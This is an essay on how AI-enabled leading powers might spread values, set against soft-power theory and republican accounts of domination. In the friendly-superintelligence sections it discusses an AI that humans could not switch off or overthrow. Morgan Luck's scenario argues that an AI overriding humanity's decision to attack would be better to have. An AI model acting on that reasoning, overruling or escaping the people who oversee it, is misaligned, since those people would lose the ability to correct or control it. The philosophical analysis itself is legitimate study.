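# Value export and benevolent influence by powerful AI-enabled actors

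## What it means to export values, and who could do it

Value export is the spread of one actor's values to others through that actor's deliberate or foreseeable influence. Values here are what people hold to be good or fair, and the rules they think follow from that. Empires, churches and governments exported values long before computers existed, but AI may give one actor far more capability than those it deals with. Such an actor is a leading power, whether it is a state, a coalition, a company or an AI system. A leading power could spread its values without conquest by setting an example, arguing its case, or occasionally interfering in a society it otherwise leaves alone.

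In a hypothetical case, a leading power has AI several years ahead of everyone else's. It holds that adults should decide for themselves whom they marry, what they believe and what they read. A smaller country gives religious elders final authority over family law and schooling, and most, but not all, of its people want to keep this arrangement. The leading power wishes the smaller country well and does not want its territory. It could overrule the smaller country's government on any matter at any time, and both governments know this.

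If the leading power sent in troops, closed the elders' courts and governed the place itself, that would be conquest, which secures obedience but may leave people's beliefs unchanged. Ordinary cultural exchange also differs from value export, because novels, recipes and students cross the border in both directions and nobody steers the result. Side effects of trade are harder to separate from value export. Suppose the leading power sells tractors, the farms then need fewer workers, young people move to the cities, and the elders lose their hold on them. If the seller neither wanted this result nor could have foreseen it, it did not export its values. Once it has good reason to expect the result and keeps selling, the spread of its values falls under the definition, whatever its motive.

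Some writers think trade in digital technology already meets that condition. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2025 that governments which buy their information infrastructure from authoritarian states import authoritarian values with it. She argues for American suppliers and offers no measurements of this effect. If her reasoning holds, it also applies to American systems.

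### Soft power

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, supplied the standard vocabulary for the gentler forms of influence. He introduced the term soft power in 1990, and his *Soft Power and Higher Education* defines it as the ability to get what you want through attraction, without coercion or payment. Nye places the ways of affecting others on a scale that runs from coercion through economic inducement and agenda setting to pure attraction. Economic inducement changes what others choose by changing what they gain or lose from each option. In agenda setting, a powerful actor arranges the political choices so that some preferences seem too unrealistic to voice.

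Setting an example is a form of attraction. Honest persuasion is close to it, and Nye's *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (2019) includes persuasion in the definition of soft power. Selective interference, meaning occasional, targeted intervention in a society the actor mostly leaves alone, is at or near coercion even when its purpose is kind. An actor can move from one form of influence to another without noticing. People in a smaller country may admire the leading power's hospitals, which is attraction, but if the leading power then offers cheap medicines to any country that reforms its family law, it is using inducement.

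According to Nye, a country's soft power rests on its culture, on political values that it lives up to, and on foreign policies that others regard as legitimate. Exchange programmes show how attraction can work through a few well-placed people. Aleksandr Yakovlev studied at Columbia University in 1958 and later became a liberalising influence on the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But people can admire some things about a country and dislike others. In polls by the Pew Global Attitudes Project after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, respondents in most countries still admired American technology, music and films, while large majorities in most countries disliked America's growing influence where they lived. So the smaller country's demand for foreign AI would be poor evidence that it wants foreign values.

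Nye distinguishes soft from hard power by whether the outcome depends on what the other party thinks. In the Taipei Times (2018), he wrote that a robber with a gun can take your wallet whatever you think, whereas someone who persuades you to hand it over has to change your mind. Soft power is not necessarily good. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye (2018) gave the example of Osama bin Laden, who won over the hijackers of 11 September 2001 with his ideas, without threatening or paying them.

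The Taipei Times column counts talk as soft power only when it is done openly. Xinhua, China's official news agency, uses soft power when it broadcasts abroad under its own name, but China Radio International did not when it covertly backed 33 radio stations in 14 countries. Nye accepted that all persuasion involves some framing, but held that extreme deception can amount to coercion because it prevents meaningful choice. On that view, manipulation belongs towards the hard end of the scale, even when it feels gentle, because it bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it.

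Soft power and value export overlap but are not the same. A government may follow a country it admires while keeping its own values, and an occupied society may come to sincerely hold its occupier's values. Nye's scale also classifies each act of influence separately, without accounting for what the stronger party could do if the weaker one refused. In the case of the two countries, the stronger one could always do a great deal.

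### How hegemons change what others believe

A hegemon is an actor strong enough to set and enforce the main rules of an international order. A benevolent hegemon uses that position mainly for the good of those under it. Nye's final article, *The Future of American Soft Power* (2025), cites a Norwegian historian who described the American side of Cold War Europe as an "empire by invitation". The Soviet Union had to send troops into Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968, while countries joined NATO by choice.

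*Socialization and hegemonic power* (Ikenberry and Kupchan, 1990) examines how a hegemon gets other countries to share its values, beyond merely complying. It defines socialisation as the process through which leaders of weaker states come to accept a hegemon's norms as their own. This can happen in three ways, which differ in whether belief or policy changes first.

| Mechanism | Order of events | Main cases | Result |
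|---|---|---|---|
| Normative persuasion | Argument, then new beliefs, then new policy | Woodrow Wilson in Europe, 1917–1919 | Won over much of the public, few governments |
| External inducement | Rewards or threats, then new policy, then new beliefs | Britain and France after 1945 | Worked, after compromise on both sides |
| Internal reconstruction | Direct intervention, then imposed policy, then new beliefs | Germany and Japan after 1945; British India | Lasting change in institutions and values |

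Ikenberry and Kupchan give three reasons why people might come to believe in a policy they were pushed into. First, politicians who have complied look weak at home unless they can say they acted on principle, and their rivals may take up the new norms to unseat them. Second, acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable, and changing them relieves the discomfort. Third, officials who spend years inside institutions the hegemon built tend to absorb those institutions' outlook.

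The American president Woodrow Wilson tried to export values through persuasion, with little leverage to support it. He proposed open diplomacy, disarmament, free trade, self-determination and a league of nations, and he bypassed European governments to appeal directly to the public. Crowds in France and Britain welcomed him. The British and French governments accepted the league and some of his other proposals, but they insisted on heavy reparations and the occupation of the Rhineland. Victory had strengthened conservatives in both countries, and Wilson had no economic or military aid to offer.

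After 1945 the United States had plenty to offer other countries, but at first it pressed too hard. It used a loan to force Britain towards freer trade; within weeks the terms had drained British reserves, and Britain had to suspend the convertibility of its currency. The Marshall Plan, from 1947, worked better. European economies grew, which gave credibility to the norms that came with the money, and centrist politicians built coalitions around those norms. The United States also accepted a larger role for the state in employment and welfare than it had planned for. In Germany and Japan it intervened much more heavily, removing old elites and rebuilding institutions under military occupation. Ikenberry and Kupchan concede that Germany would quite likely have moved towards reform anyway, and that historians dispute whether Japan would have.

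The sharpest comparison is between the two colonial cases, India and Egypt. In India, the British introduced their own law, language and universities, which produced a new class of lawyers, officials and teachers who came to believe much of what they were taught. In Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882, the British governed through the existing landlords and merchants and left schools and courts largely unchanged, and no comparable change of belief followed. When cooperation broke down there, the British could rely only on force. The number of British officials grew from 286 in 1896 to 662 in 1906, and the authorities hired some fifty thousand informants in the villages. Egypt gained formal independence in 1922, while British rule in India lasted far longer. But an exporter of values does not control how people use them, and educated Indians who had adopted liberal ideas of justice and representation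 turned those ideas against the empire.

Ikenberry and Kupchan conclude from these cases that norms take hold mainly after wars and political crises, when a hegemon is remaking the international order and local elites have lost their standing. They also conclude that elites must accept the norms, since public enthusiasm is not enough, and that persuasion alone is not enough either, with material incentives or direct intervention usually coming first.

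The last conclusion matters a good deal for any hope of a purely gentle leading power, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper describes its cases as "plausibility probes" and acknowledges that sincere belief is hard to tell from compliance when both lead to the same policy. Wilson's campaign is also the only case in which persuasion went largely unsupported, and it lacked both material incentives and a domestic crisis in the countries he addressed, so we can't tell which absence made it fail. Still, the pattern suggests that if the leading power only argues, the smaller country's elders will probably carry on as before unless their authority is already failing. If it attaches rewards to its arguments, it will have more success, but it will be harder to say how far the new beliefs are the smaller country's own.

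### Who could be a leading power

Among states, the United States offers the clearest current example. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), published in March, invites groups of companies to assemble complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The packages also include standards, and each proposal must name a target country or regional bloc, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. By November the department had selected the first 33 proposals, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社) in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). American officials say the programme supports buyers' independence. At a summit in India in February, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that "real AI sovereignty" means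 owning and using the best technology for one's own people, and he rejected global governance of AI, as NewsX's *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. The programme's declared aims are commercial and strategic. Whether the models also carry values abroad is a separate question, but a government that requires proposals to name target countries could foresee that they might.

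A coalition could take the lead even if none of its members would alone. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In August 2026 the US State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported.

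Companies also play a part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) that democracies should shape the "values, rules, and norms" of a world with advanced AI, and that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company stands to benefit, because those controls hold back its Chinese competitors. It also decides for itself who may use its strongest systems, and in April 2026 it released one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners.

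No AI system is a leading power in its own right today. Anthropic describes the same model as able to find software vulnerabilities and chain them together autonomously, which gives it considerable power over other people's infrastructure, but Anthropic controls access to it. An AI system would count as a leading power if it had a comparable advantage across many fields and pursued aims of its own that no person could redirect.

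### What AI adds

Past hegemons exerted influence through diplomats, teachers, broadcasters and soldiers, who are expensive and slow to train. One AI model can talk separately with millions of people at once, ministers as well as voters, and tailor its argument to each of them, whereas Wilson had to give one speech to a whole crowd. New abilities may also spread quickly through an organisation that runs on AI. Anthropic expects that a government with a newly capable model could put it to military use in weeks, rather than the years that older technologies took.

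The gap between the leader and the rest could also exceed anything in the historical cases. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's remains eight times the size. Forethought considers what happens if AI can do both mental and physical work, so that output buys more labour and labour produces more output. In its simplest model, output follows

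Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to the size of the economy. The larger country grows faster because it is larger, its lead widens, and it ends up with more than 99% of world output. The model leaves out trade and the copying of technology, and the essay regards copying as a strong reason for doubt; how likely such a lead is belongs with the arguments for a benevolent hegemon.

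The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make "complete world domination" possible. An actor can be a hegemon without this advantage, since the countries under it may still be able to defeat it together or build their own order. An actor with the advantage faces no such check, but it may choose not to take anything. Forethought notes that a country could reach this position through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

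The leading power in the example has good intentions and something close to this advantage over the smaller country. Bostrom's phrase refers to control of the whole world. Political philosophers use "domination" to describe a relationship in which one party has the power to interfere in another's choices and the other does not control that power, whether or not it is ever used. The question about the two countries concerns domination in the philosophers' sense. Can the leading power spread its values by example, honest argument and rare interference without dominating the people of the smaller country? If it can, what would have to be true of the leading power, its values and the means those people have to refuse them?

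## Domination: whether power used kindly still makes others unfree

A slave may have a kind master who lets him work, travel and speak as he likes, and has never punished him. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think this slave is plainly unfree, because he needs his master's permission for everything he does. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you or is likely to, he is about as free as anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists slavery, tyranny and patriarchal marriage as standard examples of domination, and some philosophers reject any theory of domination that cannot explain them.

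Like the kind master, the leading power in the example means well and seldom acts, but it could overrule the smaller country whenever it chose. Whether this means it dominates the people there is a separate question from whether the domination is bad enough to outweigh the good it does them. It could dominate them and still leave them better off than they would be without it.

### Pettit's definition

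Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, gave the definition that most writers start from in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies it to AI. On this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, which means roughly at its own discretion.
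3. The interference would affect at least some of the choices open to the other.

How we judge value export depends a good deal on what counts as interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference to include removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating how someone perceives it. Setting an example and arguing honestly are therefore not interference. But the leading power would be interfering with voters in the smaller country if it lied to them about the effects of their family law, even if it sent no soldiers or officials across the border. Inducements are harder to classify. Offering a country cheap medicines leaves its existing options unchanged, but once its hospitals depend on the medicines, threatening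 to stop the supply attaches a penalty to disobedience.

The capacity also has to exist already. Pettit distinguishes what an agent can do now from the possibility that some agent might one day have the power. A government whose laboratories may overtake everyone else's in five years does not yet dominate anybody, although its neighbours have reason to worry in proportion to how likely this is. The agent must also know what it can do. If a company's AI model could shut down a foreign power grid but nobody at the company knows this, the company has the means but does not have the power, in Pettit's sense, until its staff find out.

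Pettit has reworked the word "arbitrary" more than once. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) records that in 1996 he wrote of a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". In 1997 he called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. By 2012 he preferred "uncontrolled", meaning that the person subject to the interference does not control it. Throughout, "arbitrary" has meant something closer to "unchecked", not "unjustified", so one can call a power arbitrary without first deciding whether its use is good. The later wording also makes clear that a master who carefully studies his slave's interests still dominates the slave, who gains no control. Under the 1997 wording, someone might think that such a master is tracking those interests and so does not dominate.

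Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains control with the example of a drinks cabinet. You give a friend the key and make him promise to return it only 24 hours after you ask. When he makes you wait, he interferes with your choice but does not dominate you, because you set the terms. He does dominate you if he keeps the key longer because he has decided you should not drink. The principle Simpson draws from such cases is that a power to interfere is harmless only if something outside the powerful party's own will controls it. Goodwill or a sincere belief that interference is wrong is not enough, since the powerful party could abandon either.

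Pettit thinks that some exposure to another's power is minor, but that domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that are important for a good life in a given society and that everyone there can exercise at once, such as speech, association and where to live. He allows the list to vary with culture and technology, which gives the smaller country some room to write its own. But he also wants everyone in a society to enjoy these liberties equally, and it is hard to see how a young woman who needs the elders' consent to marry enjoys them equally with the elders.

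Nobody is completely protected from everybody else, so Pettit proposes a threshold, which he calls the eyeball test. People have enough security when they can look others in the eye without the others' power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow treats the test as a guide to whether people feel dominated, but Pettit's version concerns whether they have good reason for fear or deference, because a brave slave may feel no fear and a timid citizen may fear everyone. So it would prove little if the smaller country's ministers were relaxed in the leading power's company. It would matter more whether a minister who wanted to ban the leading power's AI tutors from schools had good reason to find out first how that power would react.

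Law is not the only protection against domination. Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, can be enough to stop the rich from using certain powers over the poor. But ostracism works on people who need others' company or business, and an actor close to a decisive strategic advantage may need very little from anyone.

### From persons to peoples

Pettit extended the idea to international relations in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). According to Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, Pettit suggested there that states could identify a set of international basic liberties that all of them can enjoy at the same time. Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) describes a world in which states do not dominate their own members and no other state, international agency or multinational company dominates a people as a whole.

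These two aims can conflict. The smaller country's elders probably dominate those of its people who want to live differently, and the leading power could argue that overruling the elders would reduce total domination. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on the individuals in it, which seems to leave this argument available to the leading power. He has also held that only states that represent their people can claim protection from domination by others. By that rule, the smaller country's claim depends on whether its people could take away the elders' authority if they wished. Most of them approve of the arrangement, but their approval doesn't show that they control it.

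In *The Domination of States* (2016), Dorothea Gädeke rejects both the rule and the argument. She holds that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people in their power to decide how they are constituted, whether or not the state represents them, and that freeing individuals cannot justify this. Her view protects the smaller country even if its institutions are bad. That is attractive if outsiders tend to misjudge other societies, but much less so to the young woman who needs the elders' consent.

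Cécile Laborde, a political theorist now at Oxford, puts more weight on material inequality. In *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2010), she argues that republicans have good reason to curb the global inequalities that underpin what she calls capability-denying domination. Enroth quotes her as deriving two duties from the republican ideal, to lift people out of absolute poverty and to curb or neutralise the power of dominant states. A generous leading power might fulfil the first duty while increasing its own dominance, for instance by supplying medicines that a smaller country comes to depend on.

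Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation has created forms of unchecked power through which companies and other non-state actors, as well as states, can dominate a state. Hamilton makes a similar case about technology companies, whose algorithms can influence elections in countries that have little control over those companies. The companies operate across many borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them.

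### A friendly superintelligence as master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about this future hope to make such machines friendly. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that making a superintelligence friendly would not solve the problem. He uses Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every area of interest.

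1. We should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another agent can interfere in their choices without their control.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices and could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wants and leave its power as it was.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and we would be unfree.
6. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

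Sparrow takes premise 3 from the literature on superintelligence, and the argument depends on it. If people could still reliably switch the system off, its power would not be uncontrolled. Premise 2 also assumes that the system is an agent. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, hold that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. They think that government by algorithm could even reduce domination, because it takes discretion away from officials. But this requires that citizens can influence whoever builds and runs the algorithm, since otherwise it may transmit its makers' will. So when a government or company uses AI as a tool, the government or company is the one dominating people, and premise 2 applies to the AI only if it has aims of its own.

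Sparrow considers three replies. One is that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interest. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and cites Pettit's requirement that people be able to effectively contest decisions that do not suit their interests or ideas as they see them. Even if the leading power were right that the smaller country's children would do better in different schools, that would not give their parents any say in the decision.

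Sparrow sees some merit in having the AI ask us first and merely carry out what we decide, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens and be unable to carry on if it fails to convince them. The citizens' ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it, and by premise 3 nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Similarly, the leading power could hold a referendum in the smaller country before every intervention and respect each result, but the vote would bind it only for as long as it chose to be bound.

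The remaining option is to build the AI so that it never wants to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he argues that we would still be subject to the machine's whims, because it could "eat" us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it could not act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that a machine with such fixed limits would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose those limits on a superintelligence. He adds that fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistakes it had made about our interests.

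Morgan Luck responds to the doubt about agency in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). Most people are incapable of forming a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. Similarly, a perfectly good God could not form any immoral desire, and philosophers of religion do not usually think this prevents God from being an agent. Simpson notes a passage in which Pettit accepts that an internal restraint can prevent domination if it is disabling, as a phobia is. By Pettit's account, an AI that could not form the relevant desires might therefore not dominate anyone.

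But those desires would have to include kind ones. A machine that could never want to harm us might still want to correct our diet, schools or religion for our own good, and paternalism is one of Pettit's main examples of domination. To avoid dominating us in his sense, the machine would have to be incapable of interfering except on terms set by the people affected, which is a much larger restriction than being incapable of cruelty. A state could hardly have such a built-in incapacity, because its officials and voters change.

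Luck's broader reply applies Sparrow's argument to God, whom he defines, following the philosopher Richard Swinburne, as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in human life, and humans could not control that interference. Goodness does not remove that power, consultation would leave us unable to overthrow God, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument is sound, we should also want God not to exist. Anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must therefore reject one of the argument's premises.

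Someone who cares enough about independence can accept that conclusion and say they would rather there were no God, so the parallel probably doesn't refute Sparrow. But it shows how much the step from 5 to 6 assumes. We might be unfree under a friendly superintelligence and still have reason to want it, as believers have reason to want God, unless freedom outweighs everything else. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

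### Whether only the probability of interference counts

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that unused power makes anyone unfree. According to Simpson, they think expected non-interference, meaning freedom from interference weighted by how probable it is over time, can explain everything worth having in republican freedom, including the assurance it gives. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but lives as a recluse. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours but does not reduce their freedom.

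A made-up case shows where this view differs from Pettit's. Suppose the smaller country could live either under the kind leading power or beside a hostile neighbour that alliances and defences usually hold back. Let *w* be the chance that the stronger party wants to interfere in some important choice in a given year, and *s* the chance that, if it wants to interfere, it succeeds. The chance of interference is then *w* × *s*.

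| Situation | Wants to interfere (*w*) | Succeeds if it wants to (*s*) | Chance of interference (*w* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind leading power, no checks | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Hostile neighbour, strong checks | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Carter and Kramer would judge by the last column and conclude that the country is freer under the kind leading power, where it escapes interference in 99 years out of 100, than beside the hostile neighbour, where it escapes in 95. Pettit would judge by *s*. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, write that protection should make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario where a powerful party might want to interfere, however improbable the scenario. On this view the country is freer beside the neighbour, because it has a 90% chance of resisting in any year when the neighbour wants to interfere, but would have no protection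 if the leading power turned against it.

The probability ranking depends on the powers' character. If the leading power's *w* rose from 1% to 6%, perhaps after a change of government, the two situations would swap places before its people had done anything. Pettit's ranking would stay the same. A 1% yearly chance also becomes about a 40% chance of at least one interference over fifty years, if the years are independent. How long good motives last is therefore decisive for Carter and Kramer, while for Pettit it affects only how much there is to fear.

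The two views are closer than this suggests. The 1% chance of interference might be low only because the smaller country does what the leading power wants. If the chance would rise to 30% as soon as the country expelled the leading power's advisers, then the country is not free to expel them. A theorist who measures freedom by probability can reach this conclusion by calculating the odds separately for each option. The same reasoning explains most of what is wrong when a slave has to flatter his master. Pettit, in turn, grants that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely, but holds that being in someone's power is a further reason for concern at any probability. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, goes further while remaining a republican. She describes unfreedom as exposure to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that in some circumstances people's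 freedom can depend on what they are warranted in believing about the odds.

The remaining disagreement is about a power that would not be used whatever the weaker party did. Simpson observes that it can come down to emphasis, since "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like a complaint and "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like reassurance. Critics of Pettit can also object to what he says about prison. Because he holds that controlled interference does not dominate, he has said that imprisonment need not take away a person's freedom, a claim few prisoners would accept. Examples like the gentle giant are unlikely to settle the disagreement. But nobody could know that a real government's *w* was close to zero for every option and every future leader, so in practice even someone who cares only about probability has good reason to want checks on the leading power.

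### Whether anyone could be free in Pettit's sense

Simpson thinks Pettit's ideal is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two together could. All three are currently kind, but Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, who would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Everyone is in the slave's position, because a few neighbours could always gang up on any of us. The state can protect us from the neighbours, but then something must protect us from the state. Pettit gives this task to the people, who are ready to resist a government that ignores them. But a people that can act together against a government can also act together against one person, so either the state dominates us or the people do.

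Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, replied that most groups that could act together are not currently able to. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two residents could overpower her. According to Lovett and Pettit, two residents dominate her only if, were they both to want to attack her, each would know that the other wanted to and both would know of a plan for doing it. Random pairs of residents don't meet these conditions, and asking around is risky in a healthy society. White customers in a segregation-era café met them because each knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer. They therefore dominated any Black person who came in, whether or not they did anything.

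The same reasoning applies to the people as a whole. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no similar plan for attacking cyclists. Citizens may likewise know how to vote out or resist a government without having any plan for persecuting a neighbour.

This seems a good answer to the claim that domination is everywhere, but it makes Lovett and Pettit rely, in borderline cases, on the kind of probability that Carter and Kramer thought was all that mattered. If the three kind masters could form a plan in one short conversation, the slave has every reason to fear them. Lovett and Pettit accept this, and say he has to fear the probability that the masters will come to dominate him.

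If the leading power is a state or a company, it already has a chain of command and can act across a wide range of situations, so Simpson's objection does not excuse it. A coalition could be harder to classify. Allies with a joint command and contingency plans for intervention would be able to act together today, while a loose group of rich countries might not. Simpson's dilemma returns in another form, since any alliance strong enough to restrain the leading power would also be strong enough to crush the smaller country. If Lovett and Pettit are right, whether it could do so depends on what it has organised itself to do.

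Simpson's own conclusion is more favorable to the leading power. He argues that freedom must be compatible with other people's power, since nobody can escape it, and that people who restrain themselves reliably enough do not threaten anyone's freedom. He agrees with republicans before Pettit, who thought that liberty needed virtuous citizens and leaders as well as good institutions.

### Whether the real complaint is inferiority

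Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, suspects that republicans have misidentified what bothers them. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, which Pettit summarises and criticises at length, he argues that people have a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. A person can rank lower by being in someone's power, by having less power than others over third parties, or by receiving less regard for no good reason. Kolodny finds inequality less objectionable when there are what he calls tempering factors, for instance when it is brief, limited to certain contexts or easy to escape, or when the parties otherwise relate as equals.

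Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to one another, since it makes little sense to rank a person below a committee. A state therefore cannot be anyone's superior, but its officials can. The smaller country's people might object to ranking below the leading power's ministers and engineers. They would apparently have no such complaint if a superintelligence ran everything without human officials, though Kolodny grants that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right. This is an odd result for Sparrow's example, because the word "pet" suggests low rank at least as strongly as it suggests exposure to someone's will, and some of the image's force may come from that low rank.

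Pettit mainly objects that inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, is too easy to end because it depends on the parties' attitudes and conduct. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If he never used that power and regretted having it, Nora would no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense. The same would be true if she refused to submit. Pettit thinks her problem would remain until the law changed. He also objects that Kolodny's approach makes the weaker party partly responsible for her own subordination.

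Suppose the leading power's president sincerely apologizes to the smaller country, saying publicly that nobody should have such power over another people. The president treats the elders with complete respect, but keeps the power because giving it up would let a worse government take the lead. Kolodny might find little left to object to, while Pettit would say that nothing important had changed. Elena Icardi thinks Kolodny's account also misses some objectionable imbalances of power that we can identify using Gädeke's work on "systemic domination", a criticism Kolodny takes up in *Replies*.

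### What each view would require of the leading power

All these writers could agree on the facts of the example and still give the leading power different instructions.

| View | Does its unused power wrong the smaller country's people? | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | Yes, it dominates them | Submit its power to interfere to checks that they share in controlling |
| Laborde | Yes, where inequality underpins domination | Relieve severe poverty and accept limits on its own dominance |
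| Carter and Kramer | It makes them less free only so far as interference is probable | Keep that probability low for every option they have, including defiance |
| Simpson | Not if its restraint is reliable enough | Keep its leaders and citizens virtuous enough to hold back |
| Kolodny | Only if it places them beneath its officials | Refrain from using or endorsing its superiority, and keep the relationship limited and escapable |

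Pettit's requirement is the hardest to meet. He says that to avoid dominating its own citizens, a state must lack the power to stop people from leaving, to treat like cases differently, and to choose the laws as it pleases. For the leading power, this would roughly mean that the smaller country could withdraw from the leading power's AI services and trade rules without ruin, that the same rules applied to the leading power and its friends, and that the countries living under the rules had a real share in making them.

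Pettit adds a "tough-luck test". When a decision goes against people, they should have good reason to think that they were merely unlucky, because the system would have produced the same decision without any ill will or indifference towards them. The smaller country's people might reasonably see a ruling against their schooling law that way if it came from an international body that their country had helped to set up, under standards that had also gone against the leading power in other cases. They could not reasonably see it that way if the leading power's cabinet had issued the ruling.

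Republican theorists disagree about who must control the power. Lovett and Pettit note that some want the affected people to exercise control themselves, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by those people's allies or by well-designed legal constraints. On the looser view, the leading power could start by giving foreigners standing in its own courts, if those courts could stop its government. A further problem is whether any institution could constrain a power so much more capable than the people it affects.

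### Whether domination could be worth accepting

Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and asks whether we should mind. He compares two futures in which a friendly AI helps humanity develop technologies that leave people decadent and fearful, and humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better to have, even though it dominates humanity.

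Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. An agent of the right kind would leave us as much freedom as possible, while keeping the power to interfere when that was right. He finds support in Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck uses her argument only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children. He also says that preventing a wrong is not always reason enough to interfere. For example, it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

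The two futures show that somebody should be able to stop an atrocity. Republicans agree, since they want the law to restrain murderers. They object to a restraining power that nobody controls, and Luck's case supports such a power only if no controlled one could do the job. Humanity might have authorized the AI in advance to stop humans from attacking others, much as the drinker hands over his key. The AI would then be interfering on humanity's own terms. But if a corrupted humanity could cancel the authority at short notice, it would do so before attacking, and if later generations could never cancel it, they would live under a power they did not control. Luck is right that some protection of this kind may be worth a loss of freedom, but that loss is a reason to keep the uncontrolled part of the power as small as possible.

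Luck's argument also fits some cases of value export better than others. The AI in his story protects third parties from humanity. If the smaller country's government began to massacre a minority, the leading power would be in a similar position, and most people would want it to act. But its disagreement with the elders about marriage and schooling is mostly about how the smaller country's people should live their own lives, so respect for their freedom weighs more heavily against interference. The young woman who cannot marry without the elders' consent falls between these two cases. Luck expects that a superintelligence would see such borderline cases more clearly than we do, but he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent. A leading power made up of humans would have to judge these cases by the same values it wants to export.

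## Influence by example, trade and membership

A country that only sets an example does not interfere with anybody, in Pettit's sense. Example is therefore the safest way for the leading power to spread its values, if it works. Trade and alliance membership may lead a smaller country to adopt more of those values, but they also give it something to lose if it refuses.

### Why societies copy successful ones

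*From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (Gunitsky, 2014) describes how more than a dozen new European states adopted democratic institutions such as parliaments and universal suffrage after the First World War. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks such waves of reform follow "hegemonic shocks", in which a great power suddenly rises or falls. His book *Aftershocks* (Gunitsky, 2017) examines four from the twentieth century: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. After a shock, a rising power may impose its form of government by force or reward other states for adopting it, and other states may also copy it unprompted.

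Foreigners normally find it hard to judge how well a system of government works, because a rich country may just be lucky and all governments praise their own systems. A war or a slump strains rival systems at the same time, so people can see which ones cope. Gunitsky adds that winning makes a system look morally right as well as effective. His article *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) reports statistical tests in which shifts of power among the leading states helped explain the waves of democracy, fascism and communism, independently of domestic conditions and of spread between neighbours.

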